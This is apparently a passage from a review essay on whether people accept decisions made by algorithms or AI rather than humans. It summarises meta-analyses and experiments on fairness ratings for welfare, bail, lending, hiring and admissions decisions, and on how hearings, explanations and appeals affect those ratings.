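| Social welfare | −0.40 | 15 |
| Operations and management | −0.12 | 167 |
| Comparison with a human expert | −0.27 | 355 |
| Comparison with a non-expert | 0.01 | 83 |
| Each person judges both | −0.38 | 47 |
| Each person judges only one | −0.19 | 393 |
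| Studies from 2015 to 2019 | −0.42 | 97 |
| Studies from 2020 onwards | −0.12 | 300 |

The preference is about twice as strong as average in legal matters and social welfare, where machines are most likely to exercise authority over people. But only 43 of the 440 results come from these two areas. Many of the others concern consumer products, entertainment and work, so the overall average is a poor guide to how people feel about being refused a benefit by a machine. The figures on autonomy are consistent with the gap in the Rutgers poll between letting AI assist and letting it decide.

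The preference for humans disappears when people compare the AI with someone without special expertise. The gap was twice as large among participants who judged both the human and the AI as among those who judged only one. Kaiser and colleagues also had people compare the two directly, which may partly explain the large majorities they found.

The drop after 2020 suggests that people are getting used to AI. But Zehnle and colleagues mostly compared one condition at a time, so the drop may also reflect researchers moving on to AI products that people find less objectionable. The newest studies date from 2023, so they provide little evidence about people who have since started using chatbots every day. For 275 of the 440 results, participants weren't told how well the AI performed and had to guess.

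The second team, Qin, Zhou and colleagues, in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, tried to explain the spread with two features of the task. One is whether people think AI is more capable than humans at it. The other is whether it calls for personalisation, meaning attention to the individual's own circumstances. Coders rated each decision on both, and the team sorted the results into four groups. After removing eight outliers, the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives these averages:

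| | Little need for personalisation | Much need for personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| **AI seems more capable** | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| **AI seems less capable** | −0.47 | −0.36 |

People preferred the AI only when it seemed more capable and the task needed little personalisation. MIT Sloan gives the examples of predicting a product's sales and estimating the period of a painting. When personalisation was important, people preferred the human about as strongly whether or not the AI seemed more capable. The team also sorted the tasks by how analytical or emotional they were, but this did not predict when people would prefer the AI.

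Deciding a welfare claim probably belongs in the right-hand column. Even if a program were better than any clerk at adding up payroll records, claimants might still want a person to look at their own situation.

### Why the same gap can have different causes

A wish for personalisation could reflect any of the three objections. The claimant with the overdue wages needed someone to look at her circumstances to get the right answer. Others might want to be heard whatever the result, or might find it degrading for a machine to examine their lives. The coders rated the tasks, not people's reasons, so all of these claimants would look the same in the meta-analysis.

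People who choose a human official over an algorithm might also be choosing discretion over a formula. A clerk who applies a fixed income limit by hand is human but no more flexible than a program. Separating the preference for humans from the preference for discretion requires more than one kind of human alternative. Johnson and Zhang (2025) therefore compared algorithms with administrative rules, lotteries and petitions, as well as professional judgement, in a survey of parents about scarce school resources, reported in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*.

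Asking several questions about the same case does not necessarily show why people object. In the EU study, the AI did worst on whether "people like me" could voice opinions and influence the decision, which sounds like a procedural objection, but readers also marked it down on results. They may have judged each point separately, or they may have disliked the idea and lowered every score. The German respondents' ratings of fairness and acceptability were closely correlated (a rank correlation of 0.91), and Kern and colleagues think both may reflect a general sense of whether the arrangement is "okay".

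Expected performance may not fully explain the preference for humans. In the first meta-analysis, studies from 2020 onwards found that people's cognitive responses to AI were no worse than to humans (d = 0.02), while their feelings (−0.17) and behaviour (−0.19) still favoured the human. That would make sense if some people think a machine is just as good but still don't want it, or if they worry about having nobody to complain to.

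## Does the preference survive when the machine performs as well or better?

Someone who prefers a clerk only because she expects a program to make more mistakes has an outcome objection, and good evidence that the program does at least as well should remove it. Researchers can test this by telling people how well each decision-maker performs. A person with only an outcome objection should be indifferent if the records are equal and prefer the program if its record is better.

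The test is cleaner when the human and the machine have equal records than when the machine performs better. A claimant could dislike being judged by a program and still accept it because it halved her chance of a wrong refusal. When people choose a machine that performs better, their choice shows that any objection they have is not absolute, but they may still have one.

### Choosing for yourself

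Schaap and colleagues have run two sets of experiments on people seeking help with their own decisions. *The ABC of algorithmic aversion* (2023) reports three preregistered experiments with 1,192 people. Each participant considered either a human or an algorithm in a story about finance or dating. The stories also varied, in a 2 × 2 × 2 design, how good the results would be and whether the participant kept control over the decision. The researchers found little evidence that people reject algorithms by default, and acceptance depended on the benefits and on control.

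Their 2025 follow-up showed participants the human expert and the algorithm side by side. (The paper reports 841 participants in total, but the three samples it describes add up to 631.) In the first experiment, 211 British adults imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income. Each adviser promised a return of either 3% or 21%, and either left the final decision to the participant or moved the money automatically. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

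The average was 3.75, which is not reliably different from the midpoint of 4. It was 6.20 when only the algorithm offered the high return and 1.78 when only the expert did, so people moved about 2.2 points from the midpoint towards whichever adviser would make them more money. Having the final say accounted for only 1 to 2% of the variation in preferences, compared with 20 to 26% for the returns. That difference is partly due to the returns the researchers chose, because few people would ignore a sevenfold difference in profit.

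People may choose differently when real money is at stake, so the second experiment gave 210 people £1 each to invest. Again they showed no overall preference (4.09), and this time having the final say made no detectable difference.

The third experiment, on dating, had a different result. A human matchmaker or an algorithm picked a date for the participant, with 75% or 95% accuracy. This time control mattered more than accuracy, and people leaned slightly towards the human, with an average of 3.5. Schaap and colleagues suggest that people would rather leave a matter of taste to another person. The meaning of "95% accurate" is also less clear for a date than for an investment, so participants may have found the figure less convincing.

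### Choosing who decides about other people

An investor who dislikes both advisers can keep her money in the bank, but a defendant waiting for a bail decision can't opt out, and the rest of the public also has an interest in the result. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, asked 9,030 American adults to choose who should make decisions of this kind. Some considered judges and algorithms that decide which defendants to release before trial, and others considered bank managers and algorithms that decide who gets a loan.

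In a conjoint experiment, each respondent saw ten pairs of decision-makers. Each profile listed either a crime rate (the share of defendants who commit a crime after being mistakenly released) or a loan default rate. It also listed two false positive rates, the shares of low-risk white people and low-risk minority people whom the decision-maker wrongly jails or denies a loan. The researchers measured unfairness as the difference between these two rates. They drew all the figures at random, from the same range for humans and algorithms.

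Based on their estimates, the table shows how many percentage points the chance of being chosen rises when each measure moves from the worst value in its range to the best.

| | Pretrial release | Bank loans |
|---|---|---|
| Crime or default rate | 44 | 43 |
| False positive rate, minority | 32 | 36 |
| False positive rate, white | 24 | 26 |
| Difference between the two false positive rates | 8 | 8 |

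The columns are almost the same even though the pretrial figures ranged from 10% to 50% and the loan figures only from 0% to 10%, so one percentage point mattered about four times as much in the loan scenario. Respondents seem to have judged each figure against the others they had seen rather than by how many people it would affect.

About 3,000 of the respondents chose between a human and an algorithm in every pair. They picked the judge 7.6 percentage points more often than the algorithm (roughly 54% to 46%) and the bank manager 4.3 points more often. Kaiser and colleagues found far larger majorities for humans when they gave respondents little information about performance. On average, respondents chose the algorithm as often as the judge only when its crime rate was about 8 points lower than the judge's. No reduction in the racial difference would have been enough to make them choose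 the two equally often.

When people chose between a human and an algorithm, they gave each measure about the same weight for both. Respondents also said they cared more about racial equality than their choices suggested. Asked directly about pretrial release, 26% ranked equal false positive rates first and 20% ranked low false positive rates first, but in their choices, low rates counted for much more than the difference between racial groups. The profiles didn't show that difference, so respondents had to work it out. However, those who spent longer on the survey or had a degree gave it no more weight than the others did.

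Performance was equal by design, but respondents may not have taken the figures at face value, so the 7.6 points may not be purely an agent objection. After respondents made their choices, the researchers asked them who does better in the real world. In the pretrial scenario, about 40% thought judges were both fairer and better at keeping crime low, and they picked the judge 63% of the time. Another 33% thought algorithms were better on both counts, and they picked the algorithm 56% of the time. If people's beliefs about real courts affected how they read the invented ones, part of the 7.6 points is still an outcome objection. Participants in the robot judge experiments also doubted the algorithm's accuracy after being told it was high. But people who dislike algorithms for other reasons may instead be more willing to believe that they work badly.

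Preferences also differed by party. In the pretrial scenario, Republicans favoured the judge by 12.7 points and Democrats by 4.5. The average of 7.6 therefore includes both people who would accept an algorithm only if it were much better and people who already prefer one.

### The same predictions under two names

In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) let people watch the predictions succeed or fail instead of describing performance in percentages. They recruited 179 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant saw ten loan applicants one at a time, with a prediction of how likely the applicant was to repay, and then learned what had happened. Some read that a "credit analyst" had made the predictions and others that a "statistical model" had. Otherwise, the two groups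 saw the same thing.

The analyst or model got four of the ten predictions wrong, each time predicting that a borrower who later repaid would not. For some participants, two of the mistakes were about men and two were about women. For others, all four were about women, so every woman who repaid had been wrongly predicted not to.

Participants rated the model's predictions as less fair (d = −0.33) and less accurate (−0.27) than the analyst's, and they were less willing to have their own bank use the model (−0.53). They also found the model harder to understand (−0.41), although everyone had seen the same information about the applicants and the predictions.

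The timing of the gap is more informative than its size. Participants rated the model and the analyst about the same before the first mistake. Both ratings fell afterward, but the model's fell more. Someone who thinks a machine should not judge borrowers should rate it lower from the first applicant, so this looks more like the loss of confidence that Dietvorst and colleagues described in 2015 than like an agent objection. Still, participants had typically seen only a couple of applicants before the first mistake, and a study this small could easily miss a modest difference.

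It may be reasonable to punish a model more than a person for the same mistake. An analyst who misjudges one applicant may have been tired, but a model that does so is probably applying a rule that it will apply to every similar applicant. The program that misread the overdue wages, for example, would misread them for other claimants too. If participants reasoned like this, their objection was about outcomes in future cases, and showing them identical past cases could not remove it.

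The reactions to bias are harder to defend. The gap widened after a mistake from the biased set, while the difference after an unbiased mistake was not statistically clear. By the end, participants rated a biased analyst about as well as an unbiased model. Two people who had watched the analyst mark down every woman described the analyst as fair. Mok and colleagues speculate that people expect humans to be biased and hold machines to a higher standard. With only about 45 people in each of the four groups, the finding needs to be confirmed in a larger study. But if it holds up, a bank could replace an unbiased model with a biased employee and people would judge its lending about as fair as before.

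### Accuracy against transparency

If people care mostly about results, they might accept a machine that nobody can scrutinise, as long as it works. König, Felfeli and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement*, using two conjoint studies with more than 3,000 Germans. Some respondents chose between algorithms that predict where burglaries will happen, to guide police patrols, and others chose between algorithms that predict who will get skin cancer, to guide screening. Respondents could also choose to have no algorithm.

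The algorithms differed in four ways:

- the true positive rate, meaning the share of burglaries or cancers that the algorithm predicted
- transparency, which ranged from none, through insight for the organisation using the algorithm, to thorough testing by independent experts
- stakeholder involvement, which ranged from none, through asking the people concerned for their opinions, to asking for their consent
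- the yearly cost, of 6, 12 or 18 euros per household

The true positive rate influenced respondents most. In exchange for transparency, they would accept a rate about 4 percentage points lower when the options were 5%, 10% and 15%, and a little over 6 points lower when the options were 85%, 90% and 95%. They would give up less for involvement. The kind of transparency hardly mattered to them, and they valued independent tests no more than the police's own insight into their system. König and colleagues conclude that citizens are unlikely to demand accountable algorithms, even in sensitive areas.

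Calling these effectiveness gains small is debatable. Going from 5% to 9% nearly doubles the number of burglaries predicted. Going from 85% to 91% cuts missed cancers from 15 in 100 to 9. People who want gains this large in return for giving up transparency seem to care about it.

These trade-offs also depend on the numbers respondents saw, as in the American study. Respondents offered algorithms that caught 5% to 15% of cases were no more likely to reject them all than those offered algorithms that caught 85% to 95%. Telling people that a human expert predicts only 2.1% of burglaries made no difference either. As König and colleagues point out, this gives policymakers a lot of room to present an algorithm as effective. People may put results first with little idea whether those results are good.

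The true positive rate is also an incomplete measure of accuracy, because an algorithm that flagged every street would predict every burglary. The profiles didn't say how often the algorithms raised false alarms. For most respondents, a false alarm would mean an extra patrol or an unnecessary check-up, but someone whom the police stop because of a prediction might value scrutiny more.

Transparency in this study falls well short of accountability in Bovens's sense. In the profiles, experts could inspect the algorithm, but nobody could demand an explanation from the police or penalise them, and residents could not challenge a prediction. The results suggest how much people value inspection, but they don't measure how much people would value an appeal or an official who has to answer for mistakes.

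Other research also suggests that people prioritize accuracy. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in artificial intelligence* (Nussberger and colleagues, 2022) found that people value being able to understand how an AI system reaches its results, but put accuracy first when they have to choose. *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025) examined algorithms designed to have a more equal impact on different groups. Support for them fell sharply as they became less accurate than algorithms that apply the same rule to everyone.

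All of these trade-offs were between one algorithm and another, so we can learn from them how people rank a machine's features when a machine will be used anyway, but not whether people would rather have a human.

### Winning and losing

People generally think a decision is fairer when it goes their way, so even when a machine has an excellent record, their opinion of it might depend on whether it rules for or against them.

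Across six experiments with 2,794 people, Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, found that when a decision went against participants, they thought an AI was fairer than a human and reacted less negatively. Most of the experiments were about the workplace. In the first, business students in Asia imagined being an intern in a dispute that either a human resources manager or an AI system resolved, for or against them. Others concerned how resources were allocated at work and who was to blame when something went wrong.

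Choi and Chao's explanation is that winners have little reason to look closely at who decided, but losers ask whether the decision-maker had something against them, and they tend to think of an AI as unemotional. This gives the AI a procedural advantage, because suppressing bias is one of Leventhal's criteria. The advantage shrank when the researchers reminded people that AI can be biased, so it depends at least partly on a belief that may be false. An employer whose system discriminates could therefore benefit from it as much as one whose system doesn't.

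A worker who has quarrelled with his manager has good reason to fear a personal grudge, but a welfare claimant would not suspect one in a clerk she had never met. The worker's view of an AI may therefore depend as much on what he thinks of managers as on what he thinks of machines.

In *Artificial fairness?*, Hobson and colleagues (2021) had people read about successful or unsuccessful police decisions made by an officer or an algorithm. People thought a decision was less fair and less appropriate when the algorithm made it. Yet those who read about a successful algorithmic decision were more supportive of the police using algorithms in general. A good result seems to have made the technology more acceptable, even though people still saw the algorithm's decisions as less fair.

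### Why the findings conflict

One explanation is that people treat private choices and public power differently. An investor who hands a decision to an algorithm bears the consequences herself and can usually take the decision back. A court or police force imposes its decisions on people who never agreed to the method. The results roughly fit this explanation. Investors in Schaap's study had no preference for humans, respondents in the American conjoint had a small preference for human bank managers and a larger one for human judges, and readers in Hobson's study rated the police algorithm as less fair.

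But there are exceptions. People leaned towards the human in dating, although it is one of the most private decisions, and workers who lost out thought the AI was fairer, even though their employer has power over them. The studies also differ in their participants, their questions and the size of the benefits on offer, so none of them isolates the effect of public power. An experiment could do that by keeping the decision and the error rates the same and varying only whether the person affected can refuse to let the machine decide.

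How the question is asked may matter as much. Someone who chooses a human over a better machine has to accept worse results, but someone who only rates the machine as less fair does not. The same person could, without contradiction, choose an algorithm for bail because it makes fewer mistakes and rate it as less fair than a judge. This can't be the whole explanation, because Bansak and Paulson asked for both choices and ratings, and respondents favored the human in both.

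People who rate one decision-maker alone also have to supply their own standard. They may expect a model to be nearly perfect and an analyst to make occasional mistakes, so four mistakes in ten would look worse from the model. That could explain why Schaap's investors, who compared the two directly, showed no preference, while Mok's participants, who saw only the model or only the analyst, rated the model lower. In the first meta-analysis, the gap was larger when people judged both decision-makers, but most of those results came from studies that gave no performance figures to compare.

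People who are told that the human and the machine have equal error rates must also guess at much of the procedure. Bansak and Paulson did not cover due process, and Mok and colleagues did not vary whether applicants could contest a prediction. Someone who believed every figure could still prefer the judge because she assumed that a defendant can talk to a judge, or prefer the analyst because she assumed that an applicant can ask him to reconsider.

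## Do a hearing and understandable reasons close the gap?

An experimenter can reduce guesswork about procedure by describing the hearing and the reasoning in the story. Chen and colleagues did this for human judges and "robot judges", programs that decide legal cases without a human.

### The robot judge experiments

Their participants read about John Smith, an invented 25-year-old who loses in every case. In the first experiment, in September 2020, 1,710 Americans each read one of three cases. In one, John wants a refund for a $2,500 camera that he says arrived with a smudge on the lens, and he loses in arbitration. In another, the police find four pounds of marijuana in his car and he is denied bail. In the third, he waves a gun at a bank teller during a robbery and she dies of a heart attack. He pleads guilty to manslaughter and gets the maximum sentence of fifteen years.

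Three other details varied independently, which made 24 versions:

- Either a human or an algorithm decided.
- John either had a hearing or did not. If an algorithm decided, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for it. The text said that a hearing allowed the decider, human or machine, to evaluate John's "credibility and emotions".
- The reasoning was either interpretable or not. Interpretable reasoning followed a flowchart, so anyone could work out how much each factor had counted and what would have happened if it had been different. Otherwise, the reasoning was too complex to describe in simple terms.

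Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that the procedure was fair. On average, they rated the algorithm 0.466 points lower than the human. A hearing added 0.297 points and interpretability added 0.305.

The gap was about 0.35 points for the camera, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the prison sentence, but the differences between these gaps are small enough to be chance. The type of case made a much bigger difference. Participants rated a human arbitrator who refused a refund about 3.6, and an algorithm that sent John to prison for fifteen years about 4.4. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration. Participants may also have had more sympathy for a customer with a smudged lens than for an armed robber.

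In this first experiment, a hearing seemed to help the human more than the algorithm (0.47 points against 0.13), while interpretability seemed to help the algorithm more (0.43 against 0.19). Neither difference was statistically clear, so the researchers ran a larger experiment in March 2021, with 5,086 people and only the bail case. The gap between the human and the algorithm was 0.578 points. A hearing added 0.287 points and interpretability added 0.295, and neither effect differed detectably between the human and the algorithm.

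### A machine with safeguards and a human without them

Together, the two safeguards add 0.287 + 0.295 = 0.582 points, almost exactly the size of the gap. The table sums these average effects relative to a human judge who holds no hearing and whose reasoning nobody can follow.

| | Neither safeguard | Hearing only | Interpretable only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human judge** | 0 | +0.29 | +0.30 | +0.58 |
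| **Machine** | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.28 | 0.00 |

A machine with both safeguards therefore scores the same as a human with neither. When Chen and colleagues compared those two groups of participants directly, they found no significant difference. This is an example of algorithmic offsetting, and they think courts could make use of it. Many human proceedings involve no hearing, and human judges' reasoning is not always easy to follow. If machines are cheaper than judges, a court might be able to offer everyone a hearing before a machine when it could not afford to offer everyone a hearing before a judge. (A court could also keep a human in charge and let the machine advise, which Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, have since tested.)

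With both safeguards, the machine reaches the standard of a human judge with neither, who scores about 4.4, not far above the midpoint of the scale. A human judge with both safeguards still scores about 0.6 points higher than a machine with both.

The safeguards can offset the gap, but their absence doesn't explain it, as in the invented example where an appeal helps both deciders equally. The gap was 0.52 points when neither decider gave a hearing and 0.65 when both did. Allowing for sampling error, a hearing before a machine could add anywhere from about 0.3 points less than a hearing before a human to slightly under 0.1 points more, so hearings from both deciders could narrow the gap by very little at best.

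The remaining gap may not be an agent objection, because the text didn't say whether John could appeal or who would answer for a mistake, and participants could still doubt the machine's accuracy. But the result does count against the strongest agent objection, that a machine's bail decision is so improper that nothing about the procedure can improve it. Most participants can't have held that view consistently, or the safeguards would have done little to raise the machine's ratings. A minority might hold it without noticeably changing the average.

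The experiment also bears on whether talking to a machine can feel like being heard. John's hearing before the algorithm raised the algorithm's rating by about 0.23 points, so participants did not treat it as an empty ritual. But the text told them that the algorithm learned something from the hearing, so they may have valued it as a source of evidence rather than as a sign of respect.

Two other things could have affected the size of the hearing's effect. Everyone read that hearings take place in some cases and not in others, so when John didn't get one, he may have seemed unlucky or badly treated. That would make a hearing seem more valuable than it would in a court that never holds them. But about a fifth of participants misremembered whether John had a hearing, which probably made the measured effect smaller than it would be among careful readers.

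### Why readers marked the machine down

After answering the fairness question, participants said what they believed about the decider. Chen and colleagues used mediation analysis on the bail experiment to estimate how much of the gap each belief explained.

| Belief about the decision | Share of the gap |
|---|---|
| John felt he had a good opportunity to voice his arguments | 2.0% |
| The decider understood John's perspective | 12.0% |
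| The decider considered all the relevant facts | 27.3% |
| The decider is usually correct | 29.3% |

The researchers call accuracy and thoroughness "hard" factors, and voice and understanding "soft" ones. They find the result encouraging for robot judges, because machines can become more accurate and thorough but may never understand a defendant the way another person does. On this view, the gap could close or even reverse as evidence grows that machines are accurate.

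However, participants doubted the algorithm's accuracy even though the text called both deciders highly accurate. "Highly accurate" is vague enough that a reader could imagine the judge being right 95% of the time and the algorithm 85%. Better evidence would help such a reader. But other readers might doubt the algorithm's accuracy because they dislike the idea of a robot judge, and more evidence might then help less than the 29.3% suggests.

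The low figure for voice partly reflects the study's design. Every text said whether John had a hearing, so participants had little reason to think that the judge gave him more chance to speak than the algorithm did. People told only that a program will decide benefit claims may well assume that nobody will listen to them, and voice could then account for much more of the gap.

The four shares add up to about 71%, leaving roughly 0.17 points that these beliefs don't account for. This remainder doesn't measure the agent objection. Some of the 12% for understanding may also belong to that objection, because a person who thinks only a human can understand a defendant is objecting to the machine as such.

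### Reasons about the person and reasons about the rules

In John's story, interpretability means that somebody could work out why he lost, but John never learns the reasons. Henning and Langenbach instead showed their 4,250 German participants the letters that an applicant would receive. Each participant read three refusals, addressed to an asylum seeker from Afghanistan who asked to move to a reception centre in Hamburg, where his sister lives; a mother who wanted a place for her daughter at a bilingual daycare centre near home; and a business psychology graduate who applied for a master's degree in psychology.

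An official called Meyer had signed the letter, or else it carried no signature and a note explained that no human had taken part in the decision. The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. In the asylum seeker's case, there were five possibilities:

- no reason at all
- an empty reason, that the decision followed the current regulations
- the rule, that a move is possible for family reunification, which covers only spouses and minor children, or for reasons of similar weight
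- the rule and the cause, that none of the relatives it covers lives in Hamburg and no other weighty reason applies
- the rule and a counterfactual, meaning a statement of what would have changed the result, in this case that he could have moved if his wife or minor child had lived there instead of his sister

Participants rated how fair the decision was and how appropriately the authority had treated the applicant. The table gives the average of the two ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, with the gaps calculated before rounding.

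| Reason in the letter | Official | Machine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 2.7 | 0.56 |
| Empty | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.69 |
| Rule | 3.6 | 3.1 | 0.47 |
| Rule and cause | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.17 |
| Rule and counterfactual | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.21 |

Reasons improved the ratings of both deciders, but only reasons about the applicant's own case brought the ratings much closer together. Giving such a reason added about 1.2 points for the machine and 0.8 for the official. A machine that did so scored 3.9, higher than an official who gave no reason (3.2) or quoted only the rule (3.6). Reasons therefore more than offset the machine's disadvantage in these comparisons, and the effect was much larger than in the bail experiment.

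The size of the remaining gap depended on the case. When the reason given was a cause or a counterfactual, the gap was less than 0.1 points for the master's degree and about 0.2 for the asylum seeker, and neither figure is clearly different from zero. For daycare it was about 0.3, which is clearly different from zero but around half the gap without reasons.

Readers may already assume that an official has considered the applicant's circumstances, but not that a machine has. That fits the bail experiment, where doubts about thoroughness accounted for over a quarter of the gap. It would also explain why the empty reason did not narrow the gap, since a program could print the same sentence on every letter.

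Personal reasons may also convince readers that the refusal was correct. Readers who learn that the rule doesn't cover sisters can see that the refusal follows from it. Henning and Langenbach found that these reasons narrowed the gap in ratings of the decision at least as much as the gap in ratings of the applicant's treatment. So although giving reasons is part of procedure, it may work largely by answering objections to the outcome.

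This could be why interpretability did not narrow the gap in the bail experiment. Participants knew that someone could follow the reasoning, but they never saw it, so they couldn't check whether the algorithm had treated John correctly. The decisions also differ, because an official applying a family reunification rule can point to the fact that settles the case, while bail depends on predicting what a defendant will do, and no letter can show that a prediction is right. Henning and Langenbach say their cases had clear criteria and that reasons might work differently where a decision calls for discretion or relies on correlations.

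### Which explanations help in hiring

*Who Made That Decision and Why?* (2024) reports a similar experiment about job applications, with 3,068 American workers from Mechanical Turk. A human expert or an AI system considered a candidate and recommended hiring her, recommended against it, or made no decision. Some participants got no explanation, and the others got one of five kinds:

- a similar case from the past
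- the results of an audit of the decision process
- figures on the age, gender and other characteristics of past candidates
- a measure of how much each of the candidate's qualities had counted
- an account of how changes in those qualities would have altered the recommendation

Participants thought the human was fairer than the AI when they got no explanation, and also when the explanation gave figures on past candidates or showed how much each quality had counted. When the explanation described a similar case, an audit or what would have changed the result, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in perceived fairness.

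The last of these is the same as the counterfactual in the German letters, so the two studies agree on it. Their other results are harder to reconcile. The gap remained with an explanation of how much each quality counted, which is information about the individual candidate, but no gap was detectable with an audit, which concerns the system as a whole. Perhaps people want some assurance that the decision was sound and don't mind whether it comes from the details of the case or from somebody who has inspected the system.

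The evidence is too thin to rank the explanations with confidence. The overall gap between human and AI was tiny, with a correlation of about 0.07 between who decided and how fair people found the decision. Splitting the participants by explanation left about 250 in each group, so a gap this small could easily disappear by chance in some comparisons and not in others. The AI also only recommended whether to hire someone, so the study concerns advice more than authority.

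### Fixed rules and learned rules

An agency can also make a machine easier to understand by having it apply published rules instead of learning from past decisions. Grange, in *Algorithmically Controlled Automated Decision-Making and Societal Acceptability* (2022), compared the two approaches in a study of university admissions. The 300 participants, all North American students or recent graduates, imagined applying to a graduate programme where either a staff member or a computer system assessed candidates. The assessor either applied the university's published criteria or predicted who would finish the programme. The computer based its predictions on past admissions data, and the staff member relied on experience.

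Participants rated the procedure's fairness at 4.20 out of 7 with published criteria and 4.02 with predictions. The difference could be chance, but the study was too small to rule out an advantage for published criteria as large as the 0.3 points that interpretability added in the bail experiment.

Whether a human or a computer decided made no detectable difference to how fair people found the procedure either. This may be due to how Grange measured fairness. The score averages six questions, which cover bias, accurate information, consistency, explanations, transparency and the correction of mistakes. If people expected a computer to be more consistent than a human but worse at correcting its mistakes, the two opinions would cancel out in the average. Chen's participants gave a single overall judgement, so they could give more weight to whatever bothered them most.

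A difference did appear when Grange asked whether participants worried that the process would ignore what was unique about them. That worry averaged 5.20 out of 7 for the computer and 4.70 for the human. It resembles the doubts about thoroughness in the bail case, and a letter that discusses the applicant's own circumstances addresses it directly. The figure for the human is high too, so many applicants evidently don't expect much individual attention from admissions staff. (All the participants had won a university place before. People whom a university had turned down might have been more suspicious of both.)

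### Reassurance and correction

None of these experiments tested whether a hearing or a reason led to better decisions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use their findings cynically, by holding long hearings that never change the result or by giving soothing but false explanations. The German letters suggest that even an empty reason might work. The one they used gave the applicant no information, since every agency is supposed to follow the regulations, but it added 0.3 to 0.4 points for both officials and machines.

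When an official refused the master's applicant, participants thought it was fairer to cite "the applicable regulations" than to state the admission rule, although the rule was more informative. Henning and Langenbach suggest that the rule may have been too long. Another possibility is that it made the refusal look like a mistake. The rule set a grade limit of 2.10, and participants knew that the applicant had 1.90, which is better under the German system. She had failed a different requirement, but the letter that quoted only the rule did not say so. If this explanation is right, stating the rule lowered the rating because participants could check the refusal against it.

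Some participants in the hiring experiment saw a recommendation to hire a weak candidate or reject a strong one, and they gave it a low fairness rating whoever made it. The experiment could have shown whether explanations make people more tolerant of such bad recommendations, but the researchers combined them with the sensible ones when comparing explanations.

Understandable reasoning can also help people evade the law when a machine relies on indirect signs of the behavior the law regulates. Chen and colleagues imagine a robot judge that fines drivers of flashy cars more heavily because they tend to speed. A reckless driver who found this out could paint her red car black and keep speeding. If the fine depended only on her speed, she would have to slow down to reduce it, which is the purpose of the law.

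The welfare claimant with the overdue wages needs to see the monthly income figure that the program used, because she would notice at once that it was too high. An empty reason would be useless to her. Her letter did give a reason about her own case, that her income was over the limit. Reasons of this kind nearly closed the gap in Germany, but without the figure, this one doesn't help her find the error. The mother in the daycare case also can't check the reason in her letter, that the centres she chose have no free places. Yet this reason raised fairness ratings by almost 1.5 points, more than any other in the study.

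## Does a right of appeal make machine decisions acceptable, and who should hear it?

Even if the benefits office printed the income figure in its letters, the claimant might have no way to object to it. If the office did have an objection form, whoever read it might be as powerless to act on the objection as the person who answered the phone.

The kind of reason people are given for a decision also matters. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes contesting a decision, which people do because they think it is wrong, from seeking recourse, which people do when they accept the decision as correct and want to know how to get a different one. "We would have approved your claim if you earned $300 a month less" helps someone seeking recourse, but not a claimant who already earns $300 less than the figure the program used.

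### An experiment with a rejected loan

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, varied explanations, human oversight and appeals in a single experiment. Their 267 participants read about Kim, who applies for a loan on a bank's website and gets a rejection a few hours later. An algorithm assessed the application in every version of the story. Four other details varied, which made 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 versions:

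- Kim got no explanation, or learned how much each piece of information had counted and what would have changed the result.
- The process was fully automatic, or a bank employee checked the decisions that the algorithm was unsure about.
- Kim could not appeal, could object and send new information to the same system, or could ask a different human to make a new decision from the same information.
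- The loan was for a house or for a holiday.

Participants gave ratings from −3 to 3. Explanations improved their opinion of the information Kim received, and appeals improved their opinion of the procedure. The employee's checks had no detectable effect on ratings of the procedure, and the data were about seven times as likely if the checks made no difference as if they did.

The effects did not reinforce each other either. An appeal improved ratings of the procedure by about the same amount whether or not Kim had an explanation. This is odd, because it is hard to know what to object to without knowing why the bank refused. Participants seem to have valued having an appeal without considering how Kim would use it.

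Part of the improvement is almost true by definition. The score for the procedure averages seven questions, and one of them asks whether the decision can be corrected, which comes close to asking whether there is an appeal. Appeals had by far their largest effect on that question. They did less for participants' sense that Kim had a voice in the process or any influence over the result:

| | No appeal | New information, same system | Same information, new human |
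|---|---|---|---|
| Kim has a voice | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Kim can influence the result | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

All six averages are below zero, so participants thought that even a bank with an appeal process listened poorly, though better than a bank without one. The experiment shows that appeals improve people's opinion of machine decisions. It doesn't show whether appeals bring that opinion any closer to their opinion of human decisions, because an algorithm made or prepared the first decision in every version.

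### Is an appeal worth more when the machine makes more mistakes?

If people value an appeal because it corrects errors, it should be worth more to them when there are more errors to correct.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested this with 1,919 American job seekers. In a conjoint experiment, each made eight choices between two hiring systems. The systems wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants and differed at random in who made the decision and in four safeguards. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to a system's chance of being chosen.

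| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision, instead of AI alone | 27.2 |
| A human reviews rejections on request (appeal) | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start (opt-out) | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent experts audit the system for bias | 6.8 |

Each percentage point off the error rate was worth about 1.4 points. If applicants expected an appeal to reverse half of all wrongful rejections, it would in effect halve the error rate. That would be worth about 7 points at a 10% error rate, 14 at 20%, and 21 at 30%. The middle figure is close to the 15.6 points that the researchers found on average, but the predicted rise did not appear. Between the lowest and highest error rates, the value of an appeal changed by less than 3 points in either direction.

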